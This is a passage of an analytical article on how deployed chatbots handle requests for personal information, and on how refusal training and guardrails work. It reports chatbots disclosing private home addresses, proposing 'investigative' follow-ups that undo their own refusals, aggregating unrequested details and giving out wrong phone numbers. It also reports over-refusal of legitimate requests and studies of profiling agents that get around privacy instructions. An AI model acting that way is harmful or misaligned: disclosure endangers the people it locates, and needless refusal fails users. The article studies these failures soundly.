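# Refusing Personal-Information Requests While Staying Useful: Guardrail Design in Deployed Chatbots

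## What happens when someone asks a chatbot for another person's address or phone number?

People ask chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok for information about people and organizations. Some requests are for a shop's phone number or the address of a press office. Others are for personal information, meaning details that identify, locate or describe a particular person, such as a home address or a private phone number. Companies want their chatbots to help with the first kind of request and be careful with the second, so they use guardrails, which are measures meant to stop a chatbot from giving certain outputs. A company can train a guardrail into the model or add it around the model. Users usually encounter a guardrail as a refusal, a reply in which the chatbot declines all or part of a request.

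In May 2026, Eileen Guo reported in MIT Technology Review that three University of Washington students, Yael Eiger, Meira Gilbert and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva, had asked ChatGPT for a professor's details. ChatGPT replied that the details were unavailable, but it offered to try a more "investigative-style" approach and asked for a few particulars to narrow the search. After the students supplied them, ChatGPT returned the professor's home address, the purchase price of the home and the name of the professor's spouse.

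The chatbot itself proposed the step that undid its first answer. It made a next-step offer, a sentence in which a chatbot proposes further work it could do. The students' second message was a follow-up, a later message in the same conversation that continues or reshapes an earlier request. The word "unavailable" also sounds more like a failed lookup than a decision to protect someone, and the two have the same effect for the professor only until the user tries again.

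OpenAI said that it could not comment without knowing which model had produced the answers. This is reasonable, since ChatGPT has run on many models and the explanation could differ from one to the next. The cause is therefore unconfirmed, and one conversation about one professor doesn't show how often this happens. *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026), a short notice from the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab that borrows the headline of Guo's article, describes the students' research as ongoing.

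### Tests on named people

The largest count from a journalist's test comes from Harrison Dupré's December 2025 article, *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*. The technology site Futurism gave the free web version of Grok the names of 33 people who were not public figures and asked for their addresses. Ten queries returned a correct, current home address, seven a former home address, and four a correct work address. Grok flatly declined one query and, in "a dozen" more, gave addresses and other details for somebody else, often a list of people with similar names.

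Those figures add up to 34, not 33, so either the categories overlap or "a dozen" is approximate. Retellings also differ in which results they include. *Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, gives "at least 10" current home addresses and four work addresses and leaves out the rest. The same 33 names could therefore yield a rate of 30% (current home addresses), 64% (any correct address, old or new, home or work) or 97% (anything short of a flat refusal). The 30% figure matters most to a person who fears someone coming to their home, but it is imprecise. Even if the names were a random sample, which the article gives no reason to think, ten out of 33 would fit a true rate anywhere from about 17% to about 47%.

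Grok also gave information that nobody had requested, including current phone numbers, email addresses and lists of relatives with their addresses. This is aggregation, which means combining scattered facts about a person into a profile that reveals more than each fact does alone. When Grok returned a list of people with similar names, it often asked for more information to run a "more refined search", much like ChatGPT's offer to the students.

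ChatGPT, Gemini and Anthropic's Claude declined comparable requests from Futurism, citing privacy. In January 2026, those three and Meta AI also refused Sherman's requests. But he first asked for "someone's" home address without naming anyone. No chatbot could have answered that, so the refusals he got are weak evidence of what happens when the user names a person.

A later test almost reversed the ranking. In *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, an article for the technology site Gizmodo, Novak (2026) asked five chatbots for his own phone number. ChatGPT gave an old address and a number he had held for many years but no longer used, warning that it could not verify whether the number was current. When he asked for another number in California, it gave one belonging to a different Matt Novak. Grok refused, even after he claimed a life-or-death emergency. Claude, Gemini and the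 search chatbot Perplexity also refused to give the number, although Perplexity gave his username on the messaging app Signal.

Grok disclosed freely in December and refused a few months later, while ChatGPT did the opposite. The tests differed too much to show that xAI tightened its guardrails or that OpenAI loosened its own. Novak, a journalist with a long public record, tried only his own name, whereas Futurism chose private people. The wording also differed, and the models behind the products may have too.

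### Memorised or retrieved

Personal information can reach an answer by two routes, the first of which is memorisation. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, much of it copied from the web, and as a result it can reproduce some passages exactly. If one of those passages contains a phone number, the model can produce the number without looking anything up.

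Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, measured how often Pythia, a family of openly available research models, reproduces personal information from its training data. They collected 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from the training documents and checked each by hand. They then gave the model the text that came just before each item and let it continue with its most probable words. The largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6% of the items exactly, and the smallest, with 160 million, reproduced 2.7%. Models trained for longer also memorised more. These percentages do not apply to deployed chatbots, because the test supplied the exact preceding text from the original document, which a person asking an ordinary question rarely has, and the Pythia models were not trained to refuse requests.

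*Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) summarises earlier findings that memorisation rises with the size of the model, the length of the lead-in and the number of copies in the training data. It also describes a newer view that redundancy of information explains more than the number of copies alone. On either account, a model is unlikely to memorise a phone number that appears once on an obscure page.

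The second route is live retrieval. Many chatbots can use outside tools, such as web search, while they answer. The model writes a search query and bases its reply on text from current web pages, so it doesn't need to contain any information about the person beforehand. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026), a study of how well models can assemble profiles of people, found that models without web search turned up very little. DeepSeek V3, for example, found an average of 2.9 web addresses and facts. With search, the models found more, and for most of them the refusal rate fell to zero. The refusals that Futurism and Novak met seem to conflict with this result, but the requests and set-ups were different, and a commercial chatbot may have guardrails that a researcher's version of the same model lacks.

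The remedy depends on whether the chatbot learned the information in training or retrieved it from the web. A company can strip phone numbers from its training documents before it trains a model, but it has no simple way to remove one afterwards. If the chatbot retrieves the number from a live page, deleting that page or keeping it out of the search results can stop the leak. However, retrieval makes it harder to design an effective guardrail, because the sensitive text arrives after the model has accepted the request and started working on it.

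The evidence suggests that Grok retrieved the addresses it gave out. According to Sherman, Futurism's screenshots credited some of them to a data broker, a company that collects and sells people's details. Novak's old number and address were both in a PDF of a records request he had sent to a US government agency in 2016, which ChatGPT appeared to have found. The professor's details were probably retrieved too, because the chatbot offered to investigate and a model is unlikely to have memorised the purchase price of an academic's home, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. Guo also reported that Gemini gave out a researcher's correct phone number, but the number alone doesn't show whether Gemini retrieved or memorised it.

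### Wrong numbers

In other cases, users were looking for a business or a professional, not a private person. Guo described an Israeli software developer who started getting customer-service calls because Gemini was giving his number as the support line of PayBox, a payment app. In *'AI gave me your number'*, Cuthbertson (2026) describes a Reddit user who got calls for over a month from strangers looking for a lawyer, a locksmith or a product designer, all of whom said Google's AI had sent them.

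For the most recent and most detailed case, Pérez Colomé (2026), in *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono la IA no…*, interviewed Fernando, a 39-year-old Spanish engineer who received at least eight calls or messages between August and October 2026. One woman wanted a refund from an online pharmacy and sent him a screenshot in which Gemini Flash gave his number as the pharmacy's WhatsApp contact. Others wanted a used mountain bike, a car wash or news of an order of mangoes. Where Fernando could trace the source, it was mostly Gemini Flash. Once it was ChatGPT, which had given his number to a Russian cook looking for restaurant work.

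It is not known why this number kept coming up. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (2026) gives several possible explanations. Fernando has had the number since 2021 and suspects that a company used it before him. Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher, thinks it may have appeared on commercial pages included in the systems' data. José Hernández-Orallo, a researcher affiliated with the University of Cambridge, suggests that the models may have made it up. Google also called the answers a possible hallucination, the usual term for false output that a model presents as fact. Language models do not produce digits at random, so an invented number can recur, and some invented numbers will belong to real people. A web search for the number found nothing, which is some evidence against a current listing but does not rule out a page that has since disappeared.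 Any of these explanations could also apply to the PayBox case.

Guardrails against requests for personal information are poorly suited to catch this error, because asking for a pharmacy's number is a legitimate request and the reply looks correct. Only checking the number against the pharmacy's own website would reveal the mistake. The error can harm the people who use the number as well as the person it belongs to. One woman, believing she was writing to a clinic, sent Fernando a question about an intimate medical treatment, with her name and photograph attached.

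### The layers a request passes through

A chatbot has several parts, and two companies may share responsibility for it. The provider makes the model, and the operator builds a product on it, such as a customer-service assistant on a bank's website. OpenAI is both the provider and the operator of ChatGPT.

Developers write rules for a chatbot before anyone uses it. OpenAI publishes rules for its models' behaviour, including one on privacy. Harrison Dupré reports that in Grok's model card, which describes the system, xAI promises filters that reject "classes of harmful requests" but does not specifically list requests for personal information among them. Written rules can't block a request unless the parts of the system described below enforce them.

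When a user sends a message, the product places the operator's instructions in front of it. These instructions, which the user normally never sees, might tell the bank's assistant to discuss only the bank's own services. A content filter, a separate program that checks text going into or out of a model and blocks or masks parts of it, may then inspect the message. The model then reads the instructions and the message together. Its refusal training, which uses examples or rewards to teach it which requests to decline, affects how likely it is to decline, answer at once or call a tool. If it calls a search tool, it receives the results and may search again before writing a reply. A second content filter may check the reply before it reaches the user.

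Many products leave out some of these parts, and outsiders see only the final text. In Novak's test, Perplexity showed "email protected" in place of his email address. An output filter may have removed the address, or Perplexity may have copied the phrase from a web page, since many websites use it to hide addresses from automated collection.

### Two kinds of error

A chatbot can mishandle a request for personal information by giving out information that the provider's rules say to withhold (wrongful disclosure) or by declining a request that those rules allow (over-refusal). Both definitions depend on the provider's rules, so they are hard to apply when the rules are vague. xAI's terms of service forbid using Grok for "violating a person's privacy", but this rule applies to users and doesn't specify what Grok itself should withhold. Giving out ten strangers' home addresses looks like an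 obvious failure, but whether it counts as wrongful disclosure depends on how one reads that clause. xAI did not respond to Futurism's request for comment.

Over-refusal is just as hard for outsiders to identify. Grok detected that Novak was asking for his own number and still refused. If xAI's rules let people retrieve their own details, that was an over-refusal. But a stalker could have typed the same messages under Novak's name, and Grok would have had no way to tell the two apart from the conversation.

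None of these tests measured whether chatbots answered legitimate requests, so a chatbot that refused every question about a person would have passed them all. Gemini came closer to what companies say they want when it withheld Novak's phone number but gave the email addresses he publishes for people who need to reach him.

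## When should a chatbot withhold information that is already public?

Gemini refused to give out Novak's phone number, but one of his old numbers was already on the open web, so it isn't obvious what the refusal protected. Companies' written rules differ on how much it should matter that information is already public.

### The case for answering

One argument against withholding public information is that a refusal doesn't remove it from the web. Anyone determined to find a person's phone number can still search for the name or pay a data broker. By this argument, a guardrail mostly inconveniences people who are in a hurry or bad at searching, while a highly motivated stalker looks elsewhere. Google illustrates the inconsistency because it runs both a search engine that shows pages with personal information and a chatbot that may decline to repeat their contents.

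Many people who ask for this information have good reasons. A journalist about to publish an accusation has to reach the accused for comment. A process server, who delivers court papers, needs the defendant's address, and this also helps the defendant, who can't contest a lawsuit without knowing about it. Some people are looking for relatives they have lost touch with. For much of the twentieth century, phone companies printed the names, addresses and numbers of most households in directories delivered to homes.

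The best evidence against withholding public information concerns people who look themselves up. For *Profiling for Pennies*, researchers ran a profiling tool on 30 volunteers and showed them the results. Three quarters of the volunteers discovered information that someone had published without their consent. The researchers then used the tool's reports to help volunteers file erasure requests, which led publishers to take down the original pages and the copies. People can't ask for the removal of a page they don't know about, so a chatbot that refuses every request for a home address also stops people from using it to find pages they may want removed.

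People also disagree about whether looking up public facts is wrong. When the same researchers surveyed 60 people, the answers ranged from "not an invasion" to "severe invasion". Respondents were more consistent about the results of a search, rating a profile as more invasive the more inference had gone into it.

### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued in a 2004 article, and later in her book *Privacy in Context* (2010), that privacy depends on whether information flows as the norms of its original setting allow. Under this theory, called contextual integrity, a doctor respects those norms by sending a patient's test results to a specialist but breaks them by sending the results to the patient's employer. Nissenbaum rejected the division of facts into public and private. The case for answering rests on that division, because it assumes that once a fact is public,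 nothing remains to protect.

Nissenbaum describes each flow of information by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the information type, and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information passes, such as confidentiality, consent or a legal duty to report. Changing any one of the five can turn an acceptable flow into a breach.

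A researcher who runs a workshop might put her phone number on its web page. Years later, a stranger could ask a chatbot how to reach her, and the chatbot could find the page and give him the number. The subject and the information type are the same in both cases, but the sender is now a chatbot instead of the researcher, and the recipient is anyone who asks instead of people attending the workshop. The transmission principle has changed most, because she gave out the number so that people could ask her about the workshop, and the chatbot passes it on without any condition.

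In Nissenbaum's account, a change of this kind makes the flow of information suspect because it departs from established norms, but the new flow may still be justified if it serves people's interests and the purposes of the setting better than the old one did. If a participant who has lost the programme asks a chatbot for the number on the morning of the workshop, the sender is new but the purpose is the original one, whereas the stranger's request is unrelated to that purpose.

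The theory is hard to apply here because it works best where norms are settled, as they are in medicine, and people have had only a few years to form expectations about chatbots. The 60 survey respondents disagreed even about ordinary searching. A chatbot also lacks much of the information it would need to apply the theory. If it retrieves a number from a page, it can usually tell whose number it is and who published it, but it can't tell who is reading the answer and has only the user's word for the purpose. It therefore knows least about the recipient and the transmission principle.

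One could also object to the workshop example itself, because the researcher put her number on an open page and so, in principle, was always sharing it with everyone. In practice, few people had a reason to visit the page, which gave her a kind of protection that lawyers and philosophers discuss under a separate name.

### Practical obscurity

Practical obscurity is the protection that comes from information being hard to find. The term became established in American law through a 1989 Supreme Court case, *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*. Journalists had asked the FBI for the criminal record of Charles Medico, whose family company was suspected of links to organised crime. They argued that releasing it would not invade his privacy, because the arrests and convictions in such a file were already on public record somewhere. The Court ruled against them.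 It saw a great difference between records that a diligent searcher might find in courthouses and police stations across the country and a single computerised summary of them.

The ruling interprets one exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, so it binds federal agencies and places no duty on search engines or chatbots. But its reasoning applies more broadly, because the Court accepted that compiling public facts can invade privacy even if none of them is secret. In a 2012 case about GPS tracking, Justice Samuel Alito made the related point that the greatest protections of privacy before computers were practical, because following someone for weeks took so many people and so much money.

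Woodrow Hartzog and Frederic Stutzman made the idea more precise in *The Case for Online Obscurity* (2013) by naming four things that make online information less obscure: search engines can find it, no password or other barrier blocks access, readers can connect it to an identified person, and readers can understand it. Information that lacks one or more of these is obscure to some degree. A chatbot with web search doesn't get past passwords, but it can strengthen the other three at once by running several searches where a person might run one, working out which "J. Smith" a page refers to, and explaining what the page means.

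Removing the protection of obscurity may harm people who relied on it when they made decisions, such as posting a phone number on a workshop page, that they might not have made otherwise. That possibility remains even though obscurity was a side effect of paper records rather than a right, and sheltered swindlers as well as their victims. It also protected people unequally, since a rich pursuer could always hire an investigator. If obscurity is a matter of how much effort it takes to find information, researchers can measure whether a chatbot adds anything to a search engine.

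### How scattered facts add up

Combining facts can single people out because each added fact narrows the set of people who match. Suppose a postal district has 10,000 residents, half men and half women, with birth dates spread evenly over 80 years. There are 80 × 365 × 2 = 58,400 possible combinations of birth date and gender, so the chance that none of the other 9,999 residents shares a given person's combination is (1 − 1/58,400)^9,999, or about 84%. District, birth date and gender each reveal little alone, but together they identify most people there. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar real-world estimate by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney, that ZIP code, birth date and gender uniquely identify 87% of Americans.

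Language models extend this from tables of data to ordinary prose. *Profiling for Pennies* divides the resulting exposure into three tiers, according to how much work it takes to uncover a fact:

- **Direct identifiable information** is stated outright and turns up in a keyword search, like a name, an email address or a phone number.
- **Contextually inferred information** is implied by a single source. In the researchers' example, a blogger grumbles about waiting to make a hook turn, a manoeuvre associated with Melbourne, and recalls watching *Twin Peaks* after school. A model can infer her city and her approximate age.
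- **Aggregated mosaic information** appears in no single source and emerges only when someone combines several. From one volunteer's public posts, none of them sensitive alone, the tool inferred a weekly commute between two cities, the location of the family home and a rough level of wealth. The volunteer confirmed all of it and was shocked.

The survey respondents rated the third tier as significantly more invasive than the second. Most guardrails, and most privacy laws, concentrate on the first.

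To measure the exposure, the researchers built an agent, a program in which a language model searches, reads and decides what to do next over many steps. They gave it the full names and main affiliations of 30 consenting computer scientists, and people checked every fact it returned. Human experts profiled the same scientists for comparison.

| Who did the profiling | Facts per person | Correct | Time per person | Refused |
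|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 15.4 | 100% | 18 minutes | – |
| GPT-4o with search and reasoning, no agent | 9.2 | 92% | 5 minutes | 0% |
| Agent using GPT-4o | 70.3 | 92% | 5 minutes | 30% |
| Agent using GPT-4.1 | 100.7 | 79% | 14 minutes | 3% |
| Agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.9 | 93% | 21 minutes | 3% |

The researchers' headline claim is that the agent is over 90% accurate, within 10 minutes, for under $3. No single row of this table supports the whole claim, because the price they give is for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took about 21 minutes. The agent using GPT-4o did meet the speed and accuracy figures. So did the agent using GPT-4.1 when it profiled the 30 volunteers, who came from more varied backgrounds and checked their own profiles. It averaged 68 facts in six minutes, and 92% of them were correct.

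The number of facts the agent finds matters more than its speed. With Gemini, it found roughly 89 correct facts per person, nearly six times as many as the experts, along with about seven false ones. With GPT-4.1, it produced about 21 false facts per person, which harm the person profiled in a different way. The experts made no errors, and they might have narrowed the gap with a day per person instead of 18 minutes. But far more people can afford the agent's $3 cost than a day of an expert's time.

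Computer scientists leave an unusually large public record, and the researchers regard their results as a probable upper bound, but the models they tested are now old. The table shows that a single model with a search tool found far less than the agent. Someone who asks a chatbot one question doesn't get a hundred facts, and the evidence against answering is strongest for long, many-step investigations.

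The defences that the researchers tested rarely worked. They added an instruction telling the model to refuse privacy-related tasks and tried it on four models at four stages of the agent's work. The instruction stopped no attempts in 15 of the 16 combinations, even though they counted garbled output as a success for the defence. With GPT-4o at the final reasoning stage, it stopped 6.9% of attempts. They argue that the instruction failed because each stage looks like routine data processing, so the model never receives anything resembling a request to profile a person. Hiding misleading text on the target's own web page, a defence that individuals could use, worked at most 0.23% of the time.

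The product around a model seems to make more difference. Google's Deep Research, a ready-made research agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, refused all 30 requests. In the researchers' own agent, the same model refused for only one person in 30. Google may have added guardrails to Deep Research that the bare model lacks, or the direct wording of the request may have revealed its purpose.

The researchers also suggest measures for the organisations that publish the information, such as removing hidden data from photographs and documents and using initials in award announcements where a full name isn't necessary. They did not test these measures.

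### Putting names to anonymous text

Lermen and colleagues tested whether a model could identify people without being given their names. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their professional profiles, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and gave an AI agent what was left. The agent correctly named 226 of them (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times, at a cost of $1 to $4 per user. It also identified 9 of 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews that Anthropic had published, though the researchers had to judge those matches themselves.

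The researchers conclude that practical obscurity "no longer holds" for people who write under pseudonyms, because models can find the same clues as a skilled investigator for a few dollars and without the hours of work. This answers the argument that a chatbot adds nothing to what is already public. The conclusion is weaker as a claim about everyone, because people who link their forum account to their real name were not trying to hide, and the researchers acknowledge that such accounts are easier to identify than most.

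A broader sample gives a much lower figure. Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, examined all 1,250 of Anthropic's published interviews, most of them with people outside science, and verified matches for 43, or 3.4%. The true number could be higher, since nobody outside Anthropic can check the rest. To test models against known answers, they generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit. The five best model set-ups identified the person in 47% to 48% of these interviews. Three models could do so in 15% to 28% without web search, so blocking it would not be enough to prevent identification.

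Removing names from a text before releasing it did little to hide the speaker's identity. Wen and Li took a sample of 143 interviews whose speakers at least one model had already identified, and masked the named people, places and organisations. At least one model still identified the speaker in 85.3% of cases. An ordinary description of someone's job, combined with a project and a period of time, was often enough to identify them.

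Instructing the models to protect privacy worked better than it had in *Profiling for Pennies*. Average accuracy on the sample fell from 75.1% to 21.6%, probably because Wen and Li asked the models outright to identify the speaker, so a model could recognise the task as one it had been told not to do. But results varied widely between models. GPT-5.6 Terra, at its highest reasoning setting, fell from 95.1% to zero, while Llama 4 Maverick still named somebody in 139 of the 143 interviews.

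Withholding a name also protected people less than it seemed to. In 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the model had already come across it in its searches. In 58%, the answer still described the person by details such as occupation, employer and research area, which could be enough for a reader to identify them. A company that checks only whether names appear in its chatbot's replies would count all of these answers as successes.

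### The companies' written rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, has the clearest rule. The models must decline when a user asks for someone's private or sensitive details, even if those details are already on the web. The first version, from May 2024, had almost the same wording. In the October 2025 version, this is a root-level rule, so neither operators nor users can switch it off. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced a December revision that added principles for users aged 13 to 17.

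OpenAI qualifies this rule by adding that what counts as private depends partly on context. In its examples, a chatbot should give a user the phone number of the Toronto mayor's office but not the mayor's personal mobile number. It should list estate agents in a Texas town with their contact details, which agents publish so that strangers will call them, and refusing on privacy grounds would be a mistake. If a user wants the home addresses and other private details of everyone at a company in order to propose a partnership, the chatbot should withhold them and suggest a better way to make contact. A flat refusal would again be a mistake. These distinctions closely follow contextual integrity, although OpenAI doesn't use the term.

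OpenAI makes one large exception, for information the user already has. If the user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers, the model should produce it, because OpenAI reasons that reformatting the information adds little risk. Essentially the same argument supports repeating public facts, but OpenAI rejects it for web pages. To keep the exception narrow, OpenAI bars the model from fetching restricted material from a link the user supplies and from inferring missing information. The ban on inference matters most, because much of the harm described in *Profiling for Pennies* came from facts that no source stated.

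Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies on judgement instead. It describes individual privacy and freedom from undue surveillance as values that Claude may need to weigh against others. Privacy is not among its few absolute prohibitions, which cover extreme cases such as help with weapons of mass destruction. Among other things, Anthropic asks Claude to consider how much its help adds to what is freely available. This consideration favours giving a single phone number that appears on the first page of search results, but weighs against assembling a profile from dozens of pages, because that compilation wouldn't exist until Claude made it.

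Anthropic also has a usage policy, which applies to customers, not the model. It prohibits violations of privacy law such as sharing personal information without consent, according to the copy of *Anthropic Usage Policy* kept by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy similarly forbids users to violate other people's privacy rights or track them without consent. Like xAI's terms of service, these rules let a company close an account after a violation but don't specify how the chatbot should respond to the request.

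Three requests show how far each set of rules goes. OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules mostly do not discuss these cases, so their entries are based on the rules' general wording.

| Request | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google and xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's office email | Probably answer, as with the mayor's office and the estate agents | Probably answer, since the professor publishes it for contact | User rules give no reason to refuse |
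| A private person's home address | Withhold, even if it is online | Weigh it; hard to justify without a good reason | User rules don't settle it |
| The user's own details | No stated exception for the user | Weigh it; consent favours answering, if the user is genuine | User rules give no reason to refuse |

The office email is an easy case in principle, though OpenAI's examples don't quite cover it. In the partnership example, the user also asks for employees' email addresses, and the model answer neither provides them nor lists them among the things the chatbot can't share. A single published work address is a much easier case than a list of addresses for a whole company.

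OpenAI's rule on home addresses is clear enough to tell when ChatGPT breaks it, and by that rule ChatGPT was wrong to give the University of Washington students a professor's home address. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI describes the Model Spec as a target, not a claim about how its models already behave, and writes that it usually aims up to three months ahead of current behaviour. The privacy rule was about two years old when Guo reported the case, so a short lag in training can't be the whole explanation. Other possible reasons OpenAI gives include that training can't cover every situation and that a model may apply what it learned to new cases in unintended ways.

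A chatbot can also be stricter than its published rules suggest. Google and xAI both rely on general rules for users, yet Gemini declined Futurism's requests for home addresses while Grok answered many of them. Google presumably trains Gemini on more detailed instructions than it publishes.

Requests for the user's own details are the hardest, because the chatbot can't check that users are who they claim to be. OpenAI's privacy rule doesn't address these requests, but its rule on political persuasion faces the same problem. Its models may not tailor political messages to manipulate a particular person, even when users ask to be the target, since otherwise anyone could get around the rule by posing as the target. The same reasoning would justify Gemini's and Grok's refusals when Novak asked for his own number, but applying it would also prevent the kind of self-check that helped the volunteers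 get pages removed. The exception for uploaded files helps a little, since users can paste in pages they have found and ask what information about them those pages contain, but it doesn't help people who don't know which pages exist.

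## How is a model taught to refuse, and why does it then offer another way?

A language model that has only learned to predict text has no particular tendency to refuse, so it may well respond to a request for an address with text that looks like an address. Companies train the model further to follow their rules. They started with example refusals, then added rewards, and more recently began training models to reason about the rules.

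### From example refusals to written rules

In supervised fine-tuning, trainers collect requests and write a good reply to each. If a request asks for a private person's address, the good reply is a refusal. Training then adjusts the model to make those replies more likely. The model quickly learns what a refusal looks like, but the examples can't cover every request, and it may learn the wrong pattern. If most of the examples that mention an address end in a refusal, the model may also refuse to give a restaurant's address.

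Reinforcement learning adds rewards. People read two replies to the same request and choose the better one, and the company trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices by giving each reply a score. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. If A scores one point more than B, the predicted probability is about 73%. The chatbot's model then writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of reply more likely.

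A company can reward helpfulness and harmlessness together in this way, but it has to decide how much each should count. In the OpenAI paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) note that too much weight on harmlessness produces over-refusal, while too much on helpfulness can let unsafe details through. Anthropic faced a version of this problem in 2022. Its raters had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, so the company tried to train a model that would explain its objections instead, using another model's critiques in place of many of the human ratings.

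OpenAI trained its o1 and o3 models to reason about written rules, using a method it calls deliberative alignment. It sorts requests into categories such as privacy and writes a policy for each one. To make a training example, OpenAI puts the policy in front of a request, tells a model to consult it before answering, and records the reasoning and the answer. A judge model that also has the policy discards examples with unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains on the remaining examples with the policy removed from the request, so the model has to learn the rules well enough to apply them without being shown them. After that, OpenAI trains the model further with reinforcement learning.

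Teaching a model the rule should suit personal information, because a shop's address and a private person's address look much the same as text, and the rule depends on whose address it is. A model that has learned the rule can work out which case applies, but it has only the facts in the conversation to go on and can still be wrong.

### Deep research as a worked case

Deep research is a ChatGPT feature that searches the web over many steps and writes a report with citations. OpenAI recognised before launch that the feature would make it easier to aggregate personal information, according to its *Deep Research System Card* (2025). It therefore updated its policies on personal data, created new training data and tests, and added a blocklist outside the model. OpenAI doesn't say what is on the list.

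OpenAI tested the finished system on 55 human-written examples and 200 synthetic ones. The system scored 0.96 on the first set and 0.98 on the second, where 1.0 is perfect. A version that OpenAI calls "rails free", which presumably lacked some or all of the new guardrails, scored 0.69 and 0.78. If each score is the share of examples handled correctly, the guardrails reduced failures from about 17 to 2 on the human-written set and from about 44 to 4 on the synthetic one.

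That is a large improvement, but two failures in 55 are consistent with a true failure rate of about 1% to 12% on prompts of this kind. We also can't tell from the scores how much of the improvement came from refusal training, since the blocklist may have stopped some of the requests. OpenAI gives one figure for following its personal-data policies, which doesn't separate wrongful disclosure from over-refusal. It reports over-refusal separately for other sensitive topics, where deep research scored 0.86 for not refusing harmless prompts, against 0.79 for o1 and 0.71 for GPT-4o.

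OpenAI describes no test of personal data that ran over several turns. Outside testers, whose brief included privacy, got around some of the model's refusals, but OpenAI gives no privacy score from their work. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published almost five months later for a product that can also act on websites, does include long conversations:

| Product | Personal-data test | Score |
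|---|---|---|
| Deep research | 55 hand-made examples | 0.96 |
| Deep research | 200 synthetic examples | 0.98 |
| ChatGPT agent | Standard set, "semi-restrictive" category | 0.996 |
| ChatGPT agent | Standard set, "restricted" category | 0.988 |
| ChatGPT agent | Refusing privacy-invasive tasks | 0.985 |
| ChatGPT agent | Conversations modelled on real use, mostly with many turns | 0.932 |
| o3 | The same conversations | 0.925 |

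ChatGPT agent failed 0.4% and 1.2% of the standard tests but 6.8% of the long conversations. This fits the suspicion that refusals weaken as a conversation goes on. But OpenAI deliberately made the conversations harder than the standard set, so their length may explain only part of the difference. The standard and conversation scores count only unsafe output, so a model that refused everything would score 1.0.

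OpenAI has since released much stronger models, which refuse far more reliably on some risks. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. This improvement may not carry over to requests for home addresses, which come under a different policy. In a note added in September to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI warns that observing no failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings". The same caution applies to a privacy test with 255 prompts.

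### What the model learns

A high score doesn't reveal whether the model has learned that an address needs protecting or only that certain requests call for an apology. Researchers have tried to find out by looking inside models. As a model processes text, it represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers. Researchers can average these lists over many harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract:

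v = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless).

The result, v, is a direction in the space of possible lists. Researchers can see what this direction does by adding a multiple of v while the model runs, which they call steering.

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found a single direction that controlled refusal in the models they studied. Removing it made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. A natural assumption was that this direction represented harmfulness, and that a model refused because it had detected a harmful request.

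Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, showed that recognising harm and refusing are separate inside the model. They compared the model's representations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last of the formatting tokens that follow it. Representations at the end of the instruction grouped by whether the request was harmful, even if the model went on to answer it, while those at the end of the formatting grouped by whether the model was about to refuse.

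To test this, Zhao and colleagues gave models a harmless request followed by a question about whether it could cause harm, which the models had to answer "No" or "Certainly". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". So pushing the model towards refusing didn't make it treat the request as harmful.

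In the online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that "No" answered the question, so the experiment might not involve refusal in the ordinary sense. The researchers agreed that the refusal direction may work at a shallow level, by making the words of a refusal more likely. This weakens the claim that the direction represents a decision to decline but supports their broader point that refusing is partly about wording.

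Later work further complicates the idea of a single refusal direction. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports a separate direction for each of eleven categories of refusal. Steering along any of them was about equally effective at making a model refuse, and the choice of direction mainly affected how the model phrased the refusal. *HARC* (2026) proposes a training method that ties the harmfulness and refusal directions together, so that a model that recognises harm is more likely to refuse.

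These experiments used small open models and mostly tested obviously harmful requests, which a request for someone's address usually isn't. If the results carry over, they would help explain both kinds of error. Zhao and colleagues found that a model can refuse a request that it internally represents as harmless, which is one way over-refusal can happen. A model could also write a refusal without representing the address as something to protect, so offering to look for it in the next sentence would be consistent with its internal representation.

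### Safe-completion training

OpenAI changed its approach to refusal with GPT-5. Yuan and colleagues explain that earlier training taught models to judge the user's intent and then either comply fully or refuse, so the outcome depended heavily on wording. In their example, o3 fully answered a technical question about setting off pyrotechnics but refused a slightly reworded request for the same information that sounded more like a plan.

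Safe-completion training scores what the reply contains instead. First, the model learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out risky detail, and a refusal that gives a brief reason and suggests alternatives. Then, in reinforcement learning, each reply receives the reward

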